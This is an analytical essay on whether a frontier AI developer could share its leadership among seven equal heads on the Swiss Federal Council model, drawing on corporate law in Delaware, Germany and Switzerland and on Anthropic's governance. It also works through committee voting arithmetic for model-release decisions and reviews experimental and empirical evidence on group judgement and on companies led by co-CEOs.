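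Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, even a committee of one, whereas the Swiss Federal Council's committees cannot decide anything. A company that wanted its seven heads to stay equal would have to prohibit such delegation itself. It would also have to write all the voting rules for seven officers, since the statute's rules apply only to directors.

A Delaware company could not adopt the Swiss secrecy rules in full. Its directors may inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, so seven executives could keep their disagreements from the staff and the public but could hardly keep them from the board. Shareholders with a proper purpose can demand board minutes, so the company could not promise 30 years of secrecy for anything that reached the board.

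### Who would sign the accounts?

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a listed company's "principal executive officer or officers" and its head of finance to certify every annual and quarterly report. Each must state that they have reviewed the report, know of no material falsehood in it, believe the accounts fairly present the company's finances, and share responsibility for its internal controls. Section 906 requires a second certificate, and anyone who wilfully signs a false one faces up to 20 years in prison.

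The words "or officers" allow more than one head, and companies with two chief executives comply by having both sign. At Netflix, Reed Hastings and Ted Sarandos shared the title from 2020 until 2023, when Greg Peters replaced Hastings, and each co-chief executive has filed his own certificate. Hastings is now on Anthropic's board, so at least one director there has shared the top job.

On a plain reading, each of the seven equal heads would have to sign a certificate every quarter. The head of research, for example, would have to be satisfied that the company had accounted for its cloud contracts correctly, which would take time but might be useful. The seven could instead name one of themselves as principal executive officer, perhaps the year's president, but that would be hard to justify if the other six really had the same powers.

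The certificate fits less well with collegiality. Suppose four of the seven want to count a large contract as this quarter's revenue and three think it belongs in the next. On the Swiss Federal Council, the three would have to represent the majority's decision. In a listed company, each signatory certifies the accounts based on his or her own knowledge and cannot have someone else sign. Anyone who believes the accounts are materially wrong cannot lawfully sign, and the report is incomplete without all the required certificates. Each of the seven would therefore have something close to a veto over financial reporting.

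A similar limit applies to public statements about safety. An executive who assures investors of something he or she believes to be false risks a fraud claim. A company could require outvoted members to explain that the seven had decided to release a model and why, but it could not safely require them to say they personally thought the model was ready.

Stock exchange rules refer to a single chief executive in a few places. Nasdaq bars chief executives from being present while directors deliberate or vote on their pay, and the New York Stock Exchange requires the chief executive to certify each year that he or she knows of no breach of its governance rules. Seven heads could presumably comply with these rules too.

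### German executives manage jointly

German stock corporation law comes closest to the Swiss model. A company such as Siemens or BMW has two boards. The supervisory board appoints and monitors the management board, which runs the company on its own responsibility. If share capital exceeds €3 million, the management board must have at least two members unless the company's founding rules (its articles) provide for only one.

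Section 77 requires the members of a management board to manage the company jointly, which by default means that all of them must agree. The articles or the board's rules of procedure can relax this, for example by allowing majority votes or giving each member a separate area of responsibility. But they may not let one or more members override the majority. Many German chairs use the title "chief executive" in English, but a chair cannot lawfully overrule six colleagues who disagree. A casting vote seems compatible with the rule, because in a tie there is no majority to override.

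German executives also have some job security. The supervisory board appoints them for up to five years at a time and may dismiss them early only for grave cause, such as a gross breach of duty or inability to manage the company properly. This is close to a Swiss minister's four-year term. The main difference is that a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting also counts as grave cause, unless the shareholders' reasons are clearly irrelevant. A dismissal stands until a final court ruling overturns it, by which time the executive's term may be over.

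Shareholders do not always choose a German company's supervisory board alone. *Dual board system under German company law* (Wooldridge, 2005) describes rules under which employees elected a third of the board's members. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they generally elect half. The supervisory board appoints the executives, so the people choosing them have partly conflicting interests, as the parties in the Swiss parliament do. But the board normally looks for a team that will carry out one strategy, so the executives may not disagree much.

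Very large listed companies in Germany operate under a legal rule against one-person control, though their boards may not work as collectively as intended. An American developer could copy much of that rule, section 77 of the German Stock Corporation Act, into its charter or bylaws.

### Swiss companies can copy their government, but not its job security

Swiss company law also makes collective management the default. A company has one board, whose members run the business jointly unless they delegate it. Most boards do delegate, according to the Swiss government's online guide for businesses, *Obligations of the board of directors*. CMS's *Legal guide for company directors in Switzerland* explains that many companies end up with something like the German arrangement, in which the board supervises a separate group of managers.

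Article 716a of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* reproduces, requires the board to keep certain duties. These include the overall management of the company, its organisation, its system of financial control, and the appointment, dismissal and supervision of managers. So seven executives below a Swiss board could run the daily business, but the board could not give up its power to dismiss them.

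The law would suit a body of seven well if that body were the board. The second paragraph of Lawbrary's *Art. 716a* lets a board assign the preparation and execution of its decisions to individual members, provided that the others receive proper reports. Seven directors could therefore each take charge of a field, such as research or security, and still decide together, which is nearly the departmental principle. They could not openly represent rival camps as ministers do, because Article 717, in Droit-bilingue's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), obliges directors to safeguard the company's interests in good faith and to treat shareholders equally in like circumstances.

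A Swiss company differs most from the Swiss government in tenure. Shareholders of a listed company elect its directors every year and can dismiss them at any time.

| | Federal Council | German management board | Officers of a Delaware company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Parliament | Supervisory board | Usually the board of directors |
| Term | Four years | Up to five years | Whatever the bylaws or the board decide |
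| Early dismissal | Not possible | For grave cause, including a shareholders' vote of no confidence | Usually possible at any time |
| Can one member overrule the majority? | No, though the president can act alone in an emergency | No | Yes, if the board gives a chief executive that power |

### Four ways to imitate a minister's tenure

A company has no close equivalent of the Swiss parliament. Swiss citizens elect parliament with one vote each, and parliament cannot remove the seven ministers it chooses during their four-year term. Shareholders vote in proportion to the stock they own, can sell it whenever they like, and elect a board that can intervene at any time.

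If seven executives voted four to three to postpone a model, a board that wanted the release could reverse the decision by replacing one of the four with someone who favored it, and the executives would know this. They would therefore have much less independence than Swiss ministers, though a shareholder may think that is how it should be.

Fixed terms are the simplest remedy. Section 142 of the Delaware statute lets the bylaws set officers' terms, and the company can promise four years in an employment contract. But the section also provides for earlier removal. Courts rarely force a company to keep an executive, so a company that breaks the contract usually only has to pay compensation. A frontier AI developer could easily afford that to remove one dissenter.

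A charter clause that allowed dismissal only for grave cause, as in Germany, would be stronger but legally uncertain. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers, because it intruded on the board's authority to manage. A charter can do more than a bylaw, but a court might still doubt that a board can direct managers it cannot dismiss.

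A staggered board makes directors harder to remove. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into up to three groups, with one group standing for election each year. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. With groups of two, two and three, shareholders would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of seven. If the seven executives were also directors, outsiders could not quickly vote them off the board. However, their fellow directors could still remove them from their executive jobs, which are the jobs at issue here.

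Special classes of shares can protect directors further. A charter can let one class elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. Anthropic uses this arrangement for the directors its trust elects. A company could create a class for each of seven executive directors, so that no shareholder majority could dismiss them all. But it would be hard to decide who should hold the shares. If the seven hold their own, they answer to nobody, whereas Switzerland's parliament elects its seven ministers. If one outside body holds them all, that body is in charge. Splitting them among groups with different interests, such as employees, investors and independent trustees, would come closest to the Swiss parliament, but each group could still dismiss its own director at will.

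The fourth method is a shareholder agreement. Large owners could promise one another to vote only for directors who support joint leadership. This would bind only the shareholders who sign, and it could not dictate the directors' later decisions, because directors owe their duties to the company. Since 2024 Delaware has also expressly allowed a company to promise its shareholders that it will not take certain steps without their consent, which could include dismissing an executive. But that gives a veto to whichever shareholder holds the right of consent, who may have little interest in keeping the seven equal.

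Legal rules are only part of a leader's security. In November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. A chief executive whom staff and investors consider indispensable can be very hard to dismiss, even without special protection. One of seven equals would probably be easier to replace, so a company that adopted the Swiss model without Swiss tenure might end up with a more powerful board.

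### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. In its filing, Anthropic says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by what it does, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's founders considered this corporate form a first step. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the addition of the trust as the company's main innovation.

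Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed such concerns as well as the price.

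Under Delaware law, a balancing decision satisfies directors' duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose something that at least some people of sound judgement would approve. A board that appointed seven heads because it expected safer decisions would very likely pass this test, even if the company then released models more slowly. A board that went back to one chief executive to make decisions faster would very likely pass it too. The legal form therefore allows directors to try the Swiss model but gives them no particular reason to keep it.

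Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance, and only if they own enough stock. SoftwareSeni, a software company which blogs about AI governance, gives the threshold as 2% of the shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, so 2% would be roughly 340 million shares, more than any single co-founder owns. Many ordinary investment funds could meet the $2 million threshold. Members of the public cannot sue under these provisions, even if a release harms them.

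Enforcing the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust is much harder. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a full year, and they must keep those shares throughout the lawsuit. Someone who bought at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their shares normally carry no vote, so they probably do not count. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC have their own enforcement rights.

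If a developer wrote joint leadership into a similar agreement, the people able to defend it in court might mostly be those running the company.

### Investors bought shares with almost no say

The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders in September 2026 to approve the founders' special share, which it had modelled on an arrangement at the software company Palantir. According to a passage in the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

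On 10 November, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged prospective investors to be cautious. It had already asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the listing. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, was more interested in whether anyone could make the company miss a revenue target for the sake of safety. He wanted boards to specify who can impose a pause and who can override it, and to work out beforehand what a 90-day delay would cost. Seven heads would need that plan as much as one would, because a vote to delay has little effect if the company cannot afford the delay.

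Under Anthropic's current safety policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do not always decide alone. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses much of the risk. Anthropic has thus given two collective bodies a say in some of its most contentious decisions without changing the chief executive's job.

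Other critics doubt that such guardians help anyone. A legal paper that Fortune reported on in June argues that the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman hurt both investors and the mission they were meant to protect, because he stayed and the safety-minded directors left. Its author thinks the directors who replaced them are hardly more constrained. The argument concerns overseers who intervene from outside, so it counts more against a separate oversight body than against seven people who run the company.

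The listing still went ahead on 19 November. Large investors have fought unequal voting rights for years, but they keep buying shares in companies that have them, partly because those companies have done well. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control improves results, because the most promising companies are also the most able to get investors to accept unequal votes.

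Investors' willingness to give up votes is weak evidence that they would accept seven heads. People who give up their votes to a founder often do so because they trust that founder, and Anthropic's new shareholders bought into a company with one well-known chief executive. A developer with ordinary shares would have to keep persuading its shareholders, since a majority could elect a board that brought back a single head. Anthropic's shareholders would have almost no say. With all four of the trust's board seats filled, its directors could outvote the other three to appoint seven heads, or later to restore one, and an outside shareholder who disagreed could do little except sell.

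## Do seven people judge better than one?

Seven people usually judge better than one if each is reasonably competent and they make different mistakes. Groups in laboratory experiments beat individuals, but by less than theory predicts, probably because their members tend to make the same mistakes. The evidence supports groups in general but gives little reason to prefer seven members to five or nine.

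### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his two assumptions. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and members judge independently, so one member's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group is right more often as the group grows, and the majority of a large enough group is almost always right.

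Suppose seven members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time. There are 35 ways to pick four members from seven, so the chance that exactly four are right is 35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³, or 29.0%. The chance is 26.1% for exactly five, 13.1% for six and 2.8% for all seven. These add up to a 71% chance that the majority is right, compared with 60% for a single member. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single member and is right just 29% of the time.

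The assumption of equal ability matters here, because a company presumably tries to give the top job to its best judge. Suppose the chief executive is right 80% of the time and six colleagues are each right 60% of the time. If all seven have one vote, the majority is right 76.6% of the time, slightly less often than the chief executive alone. But if the colleagues are each right 65% of the time, the majority is right 83.5% of the time, more often than the chief executive. A single head therefore does better only when one person judges far better than everyone else, and the board must also be able to tell who that is.

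The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. How much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is partly a question of values, and seven people can disagree about it without any of them being mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a question is ambiguous, so is the standard for answering it correctly. If three members vote on whether a model is safe enough and four vote on whether releasing it would help the company, the result doesn't show what the group thinks about either question.

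### A vote on a release

A release decision can go wrong in two ways, because a company can release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this kind of choice for committees that approve or reject investment projects. Each of n members examines the project and votes yes or no, and the project goes ahead if at least k of them approve. If each member approves with probability p, the committee approves with probability

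P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The formula applies to good and bad projects alike, with a different p for each.

Suppose that each member approves an unsafe model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often executives misjudge a model. The table shows the results if the members judge independently.

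| Who must approve | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One executive | 20% | 90% |
| Two executives, both of them | 4% | 81% |
| Any one of seven | 79% | almost 100% |
| Four of seven | 3.3% | 99.7% |
| Five of seven | 0.5% | 97.4% |
| Six of seven | 0.04% | 85.0% |
| All seven | 0.001% | 47.8% |

A majority of seven approves fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single executive does. It also does better than two executives who must both sign, which was Anthropic's arrangement under its May 2025 policy. Requiring unanimity almost never lets an unsafe model through, but it blocks more than half of the safe ones. Letting any one of the seven approve a release alone is the worst rule for safety. A company that gave each head a separate field, as the Swiss do with ministries, would therefore have to keep release decisions out of those fields.

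Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold rises with the share of bad projects and with the damage a bad one does. Suppose one in ten models that reach a vote is unsafe. With the error rates above, a simple majority is best if the harm from releasing an unsafe model is at most about seven times the benefit of releasing a safe one. The company should require five votes if the harm is between 7 and 260 times the benefit, six if it is up to about 9,300 times, and all seven beyond that. A developer that believes its models could cause a catastrophe should therefore probably require more than the simple majority that suffices in the Swiss government.

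A wrong refusal also does less harm than these figures imply, because the company can test the model further and vote again. But it shouldn't hold a new vote unless something has changed. If seven members judged the same unsafe model afresh ten times, there would be a 29% chance that a majority approved it at least once.

The model assumes that people are as careful on a committee as they are alone. In practice, someone who expects six colleagues to catch a mistake may read the test results less closely. A somewhat less careful committee could still do better than one careful executive, because each member's chance of passing an unsafe AI model would have to rise from 20% to 35% before the majority did as badly.

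Careful judgement also takes time, and Sah and Stiglitz treat the cost of having every member examine every project as the main limit on a committee's size. The Swiss Federal Council meets too briefly for its seven members to form independent judgements on most items. The arithmetic therefore applies better to a body that decides a few releases and halts a year than to one that runs a whole company.

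### When all seven make the same mistake

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that judgements become correlated whenever they have common causes, such as the same evidence, training or distractions. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they may all have read the same misleading report.

Suppose that half the time all seven follow one view, perhaps that of the member they most respect, and that the rest of the time they judge independently. The shared view passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, like any single opinion. The majority then passes an unsafe model 11.7% of the time, the average of that 20% and the 3.3% for seven independent judges. That is still better than one executive, but more than three times the error rate of seven independent judges.

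A stricter voting rule hardly helps. Requiring five votes lowers the error to 10.2%, and requiring all seven lowers it only to 10.0%, because nobody objects when all seven share the same mistaken view.

Adding members does not solve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the jury theorem in which the evidence sometimes misleads everyone. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points to the right answer, plus half the probability that it points to neither answer. If a developer's safety tests point to the right answer nine times in ten and mislead the rest of the time, a majority vote of even a thousand leaders who rely on those tests will be wrong about one time in ten.

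Seven colleagues with the same training and incentives could easily make the same mistakes. The shared background of Anthropic's seven founders, for example, could lead them all to trust the same kind of test. Their shared financial interest also pushes them all towards releasing a model. An AI developer has no rival parties to supply disagreement, but its board could choose people from biology, security and public health as well as AI research.

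These people are not necessarily worse judges. Two members can be right equally often but for different reasons, so one may notice what the other missed.

The written objections in the Swiss procedure preserve some independent judgment, but the fixed speaking order at the meeting may lead later speakers to follow earlier ones. A company could ask all seven for a written verdict on a model before any of them heard the others' opinions.

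### Students in charge of interest rates

The best-known experiments on this question come from monetary policy, which many countries have moved from one person to a committee. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, ran them with his fellow economist John Morgan. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000), they had Princeton students perform two tasks, first alone and then in groups of five, with 20 groups for each task.

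In the first task, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to name that colour. They lost points for every draw they waited. Individuals were right 84.3% of the time and groups 89.3%. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points after the economists left out the early rounds, when players were still learning.

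In the second task, the students set interest rates for a simulated economy over 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. A hidden shock pushed the economy off course, and they had to work out which way to move rates. Individuals' first move was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. On a 100-point scale, groups scored about three points higher than individuals in both tasks.

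Individuals were thus right 84.3% of the time in both tasks. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of five independent players who are each right that often should be correct 97% of the time. The real groups were right 89.3% and 90.5% of the time, which is less than half of the possible improvement. This shortfall is roughly what one would expect when all five players look at the same screen, because an unlucky run of draws misleads them all at once.

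Blinder and Morgan also compared majority rule with unanimity. The two rules give very different results in the release model, but their scores in the experiments were nearly identical. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along immediately. If seven executives behaved the same way, requiring unanimity for a release would give a company much less protection than the table suggests.

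The largest improvement came from a replication at the London School of Economics. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, put 170 students into 34 committees of five and had a computer apply each committee's median vote. The committees scored 68 on average and the individuals 41. Some of this gap reflects practice, since individuals averaged 51 when they played alone again at the end. The committees also slightly outscored their best members, who had averaged 65 alone, but not when the researchers identified the best members by their final rounds.

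The benefit came partly from outvoting bad players. Individuals quite often scored below zero, sometimes far below, while only one committee result was negative, at −1.8. Avoiding very bad results may matter more to a frontier AI developer than raising the average, because its worst decision could do more damage than many good ones could make up for. The committees were also steadier. About 92% of individuals moved interest rates around more than a near-optimal rule would have, compared with 9% of committees.

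Unlike the two experiments above, *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) compared groups of equals with groups that had a leader. The subjects were 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four and eight. Groups again outscored individuals, by 86.6 points to 81.1. In half of the groups, the student who had scored highest alone became the leader, who reported the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. The leaders had outscored the other students by nearly 11 points on average, yet groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. The members' average skill predicted a group's score better than the leader's skill did.

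This result favours equality only weakly. The leaders could not overrule anyone, appoint a team or build trust over years. The students also shared a single goal and faced no crises. Blinder and Morgan warn against applying the finding beyond intellectual puzzles. They also found that weaker players gained more from joining a group, so a company full of very able executives might gain less.

A larger limitation of all these studies is that the individuals in them played alone, whereas a chief executive has advisers. A company is choosing between seven people who vote and one person who hears six others and then decides. A chief executive who always followed the majority of a team of seven would make the same decisions as the collective, and one who never listened would do no better than a student playing alone. The case for equal votes is therefore strongest where the chief executive is likely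 to ignore good advice, and none of these experiments measures how often that happens.

### Information that only one member has

Discussion made surprisingly little difference in London. Committees that talked scored 67, and those that could only see one another's votes scored 69, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff had given a different result. Lombardelli and colleagues noticed that some student groups discussed how the economy worked, while others only argued over the next interest rate. They expect discussion to matter more in real policymaking.

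The players also had little to tell one another, because everyone saw the same figures. In a company, though, the head of security may know about an attempted theft and the head of research about an odd test result. Psychologists call such cases hidden profiles. Since the 1980s they have studied them by giving each member of a group some facts that the others lack. The groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already knows and often miss the answer that the full set would reveal.

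Suppose all seven heads know the same two good reasons to release a model, and each also knows a different minor reason to wait. Each alone would favour a release, so a vote before any discussion would be unanimous. Together they have seven reasons to wait, which might be enough to change the decision. They would not learn of these reasons by voting, or by discussing only the two reasons they share. The company could require each head to submit any reasons against a release in writing, much as Swiss ministers must now tell one another about risks in their ministries.

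The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sharing information gives each member a wider view of the problem but has the drawback of making their views more alike. This is another reason to collect written verdicts before the discussion and let members revise them afterwards.

AI advisers could strengthen this effect. All seven heads of a frontier AI developer would probably consult the same in-house model, so its advice would influence all their votes. If all seven followed it in half of cases, and it passed unsafe models as often as a person does, their error would again be 11.7%. If the adviser passed only 5% of unsafe models, their error would fall to 4.2%, which is still worse than seven independent votes. Always following the adviser would be more accurate than voting independently only if it passed fewer than 3.3%. The danger is greatest when the adviser is closely related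 to the model under review, because it may overlook the same faults.

### Groups make fewer extreme choices

A betting contest in Alaska provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Each year people pay to guess the minute when the ice on the Tanana River will break up, and the closest guess wins the jackpot, which was $304,000 in 2002. In *Moderation in Groups*, Adams and Ferreira (2010) classified 290,051 guesses from that year by whether an individual or a betting pool made them.

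The average guess was 4 May for both pools and individuals. The pools' guesses varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.94 days against 6.84 for individuals. About 1.6% of individual guesses were earlier than any break-up on record, compared with 0.9% of pool guesses. But the pools were not clearly more accurate, since about 6% of each group picked the right day. The contest is also a poor test of judgement because winners share the prize, so a popular date pays less.

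Adams and Ferreira suggest that this moderation may arise because members compromise or because people with extreme opinions stay out of groups. Those who bet both alone and in a pool tended to make their extreme guesses alone, so the pools did not simply consist of moderate people. In a company, an executive with an unpopular view of the risks may likewise leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The remaining members will then agree more easily, but the company will have lost some of the disagreement that made several votes more useful than one.

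Moderation helps when the extreme options are mistakes, as rapid changes in interest rates usually were, but it does harm when an extreme option is right. If three heads want to cancel a dangerous model and four want to release it, they may settle on a release with a few extra safeguards, even if none of them thinks those safeguards deal with the danger.

Groups can also become more extreme. Adams and Ferreira cite experiments in which discussion pushed groups further in the direction their members already favoured. Seven executives who all leaned towards a release might leave a meeting more confident than any of them was before it.

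### Is seven the right number?

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1993 that boards work poorly once they have more than seven or eight members. Kerin's *A numbers game* reports that the organisational theorist Jay Lorsch put the best size at no more than eight or nine, when large American companies typically had 10 to 12 directors. Kerin describes both figures as qualitative judgements, though he thinks later research has largely supported smaller boards. Jensen and Lorsch were writing about directors who supervise a chief executive, and seven people who run a company together have far more to agree on.

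German law allows a better test, because companies with more than 10,000 employees in the country must have larger supervisory boards, normally with at least 16 members instead of 12. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does Board Size Matter?* reports that larger boards were associated with lower profit margins and a worse stock market response to acquisitions. The reason is unclear, and many of the estimates are imprecise. The result is a reason to avoid very large boards, but comparing boards of 12 and 16 cannot show whether seven members are better than five.

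In the Berkeley experiment, groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four. The lead fell to 1.3 points after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the members' average skill, and to about one point, which could be chance, after they also adjusted for the best player's skill. The larger groups did better mainly because they changed interest rates less often. The best size might lie between four and eight, but none of these experiments tested groups of seven.

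The committees that set interest rates around the world average roughly seven members, with a range from three to 21. Central banks may have found that this size works, or they may just have copied one another.

The next table applies the earlier arithmetic to groups of different sizes that decide by simple majority. In the last column, all members follow one view half the time.

| Members | Right answer, if each is right 60% of the time | Unsafe model passes, independent members | Unsafe model passes, shared view half the time |
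|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 2.0% | 11.0% |

An odd number of members avoids ties when everyone votes, but seven has no special advantage over other odd numbers. Each additional pair of members helps less than the one before, and every member adds to the work of making each decision. Independence makes a bigger difference than size. If seven members follow a shared view half the time, their error rate on unsafe models is 11.7%. Adding two members lowers it to 11.0%, while having the original seven follow the shared view only a quarter of the time lowers it to 7.5%.

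## How have organisations fared without a single head?

Several organisations have shared the top job for years and done well, but nearly all of them kept someone who could settle a dispute, such as a founder, an owner or a strong chair. Hundreds of American cities and the government of Uruguay went further towards the Swiss model, and almost all of them later put one person back in charge.

It is hard to tell how much shared leadership itself contributed to the results in these cases, because the circumstances that lead to it also affect how it turns out. For example, two founders may share power because they already work well together, and a city may try a new form of government because a disaster has just discredited the old one.

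### Companies with two chief executives

Pairs of chief executives are the closest business parallel that researchers have measured, and they are rare. Feigen, Jenkins and Warendh (2022), in *Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?*, found fewer than 100 among the 2,200 companies that belonged to two large stock indices between 1996 and 2020. At the 87 public companies they examined, shareholders earned an average of 9.5% a year while pairs were in charge, compared with an average of 6.9% for the companies' indices.

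On the podcast Freakonomics, this gap of 2.6 percentage points was described as a return nearly 40% higher, which is the same difference in relative terms. Marc Feigen, whose firm advises chief executives, said on the podcast that a hedge fund with a guaranteed advantage of that size would be the biggest in the world. But the advantage was far from guaranteed, since about four in ten of the companies failed to beat their index. The article itself is more careful and warns that fewer than 100 companies in 25 years is not much data.

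Fortune (2020) also found better returns under pairs, with a median total return of 28% against 14% for the S&P 500 index. The two sources differ on how long pairs last. Feigen and colleagues give an average of about five years, much the same as for a sole chief executive, while Fortune gives a median of 2.1 years, against 4.9 for its comparison group. The samples differ, but even a single sample could produce both figures. If seven pairs lasted two years each and an eighth lasted 26, the average would be five years and the median two. Some pairs do last decades. The cousins Henry Kravis and George Roberts had jointly run the investment firm KKR for 44 years by 2020, whereas the pair that Martha Stewart's media company appointed in 2008 broke up in less than a year.

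The successful pairs probably owe part of their record to selection. Cousins who have worked together for decades already know that they can share power, and pairs that quarrel soon split up. Other pairs start at a disadvantage because the board appointed them only when it couldn't choose between two candidates.

Feigen and colleagues also studied ten companies to find out what makes a pair work. Some of their conditions resemble the Swiss rules. Each leader should have a separate field, and both should present a united front to the staff. Others are harder to extend to seven people. Eric Schwartz, who twice shared the leadership of a division at Goldman Sachs, said that when he and his partner could not agree, they let whoever felt more strongly win. That takes mutual respect, but seven people form 21 pairs, and a feud in any of them could disrupt the group.

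A pair can also deadlock on any question, so many companies keep a third person who can decide. According to Feigen and colleagues, a strong executive chairman could settle disagreements at Oracle and SAP. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that Spotify, Comcast and Oracle all announced dual leaders that year. A dominant figure stayed at each company. Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek, became executive chairman, Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, remained chairman, and Brian Roberts, who controls about a third of Comcast's votes, is one of its two heads.

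Stock returns are a weak test of leadership. A study by Bris and Zargari, summarised in Board Agenda (2021), attributes only about 2% of the variation in stock returns to chief executives. A company that released a dangerous AI model without immediate consequences could also still have excellent returns.

### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

The Alaskan betting pools made fewer extreme guesses than individuals did. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira looked for a similar pattern in 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They reasoned that a chief executive who has to compromise with colleagues will make fewer very good and very bad decisions.

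"Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance" counts three signs of power: the chief executive founded the company, is the only executive on its board, or combines the top titles, for instance by being both chairman and president. It compares the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives to the fifth with the least powerful. After an adjustment for market movements, average monthly returns varied twice as much between companies in the first group, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points against 0.7. The companies with powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers.

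Having a founder in charge had the clearest effect on how far a company's monthly return differed from the return expected from the market's performance. The typical difference was 6.5 percentage points, and a founder added about 1.2 points to it. A second executive on the board reduced the difference by about as much as 22 extra years of company age.

The chief executive's power had no consistent effect on average performance. Companies run by their founders had higher profits and valuations. Companies whose chief executive was the only insider on the board had lower profits but higher valuations, and combining titles made no clear difference. Sharing power seems to narrow the range of results without reliably raising or lowering the average.

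Risky young companies are more likely to still have a founder in charge, so some of the link between powerful chief executives and variable results could be reverse causation. Adams and colleagues allowed for age, size, industry and debt, and after further tests they considered the pattern consistent with power causing the variability. But every company in the comparison had a chief executive, even if a less powerful one, and none was led by seven equal heads.

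There is also evidence in favour of strong leaders. Jiaqi Zheng of Oxford's Saïd Business School found that boards dismissed powerful chief executives less often in uncertain times, and that these executives performed better without being paid more. Zheng suggests they act faster and are more willing to share information with the board. Research on takeovers has found less extreme results under powerful chief executives, so the wider spread of results does not appear in every kind of decision.

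An investor who owns shares in 50 companies can accept a wide spread of results, because the winners make up for the losers. For the public, an excellent product from one AI developer cannot make up for a catastrophic release by another. So if shared power does reduce extreme results, it is more valuable at a frontier AI developer than at an ordinary company.

### German boards often acquire a chief executive anyway

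German practice avoids one selection problem, because the law makes joint management the default for large stock corporations whether or not their executives get along. But since the rule applies to all of them, Germany has few comparable companies with a single head, so the rule's effect is hard to measure.

Many of these boards have come to work much like the leadership of American companies. For decades Deutsche Bank's management board had only a speaker, who represented the other members but did not rank above them. Josef Ackermann, who became speaker in 2002, moved much of the daily decision-making to a wider executive committee that included division heads from outside the board. In 2006 the bank changed his title from speaker to chairman, although the rule of joint management had stayed the same.

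Volkswagen also had a joint management board when it sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Former managers and journalists described its chairman, Martin Winterkorn, as a domineering leader whom people were afraid to give bad news. Joint responsibility offers little protection if colleagues do not hear about a problem or do not dare to raise it.

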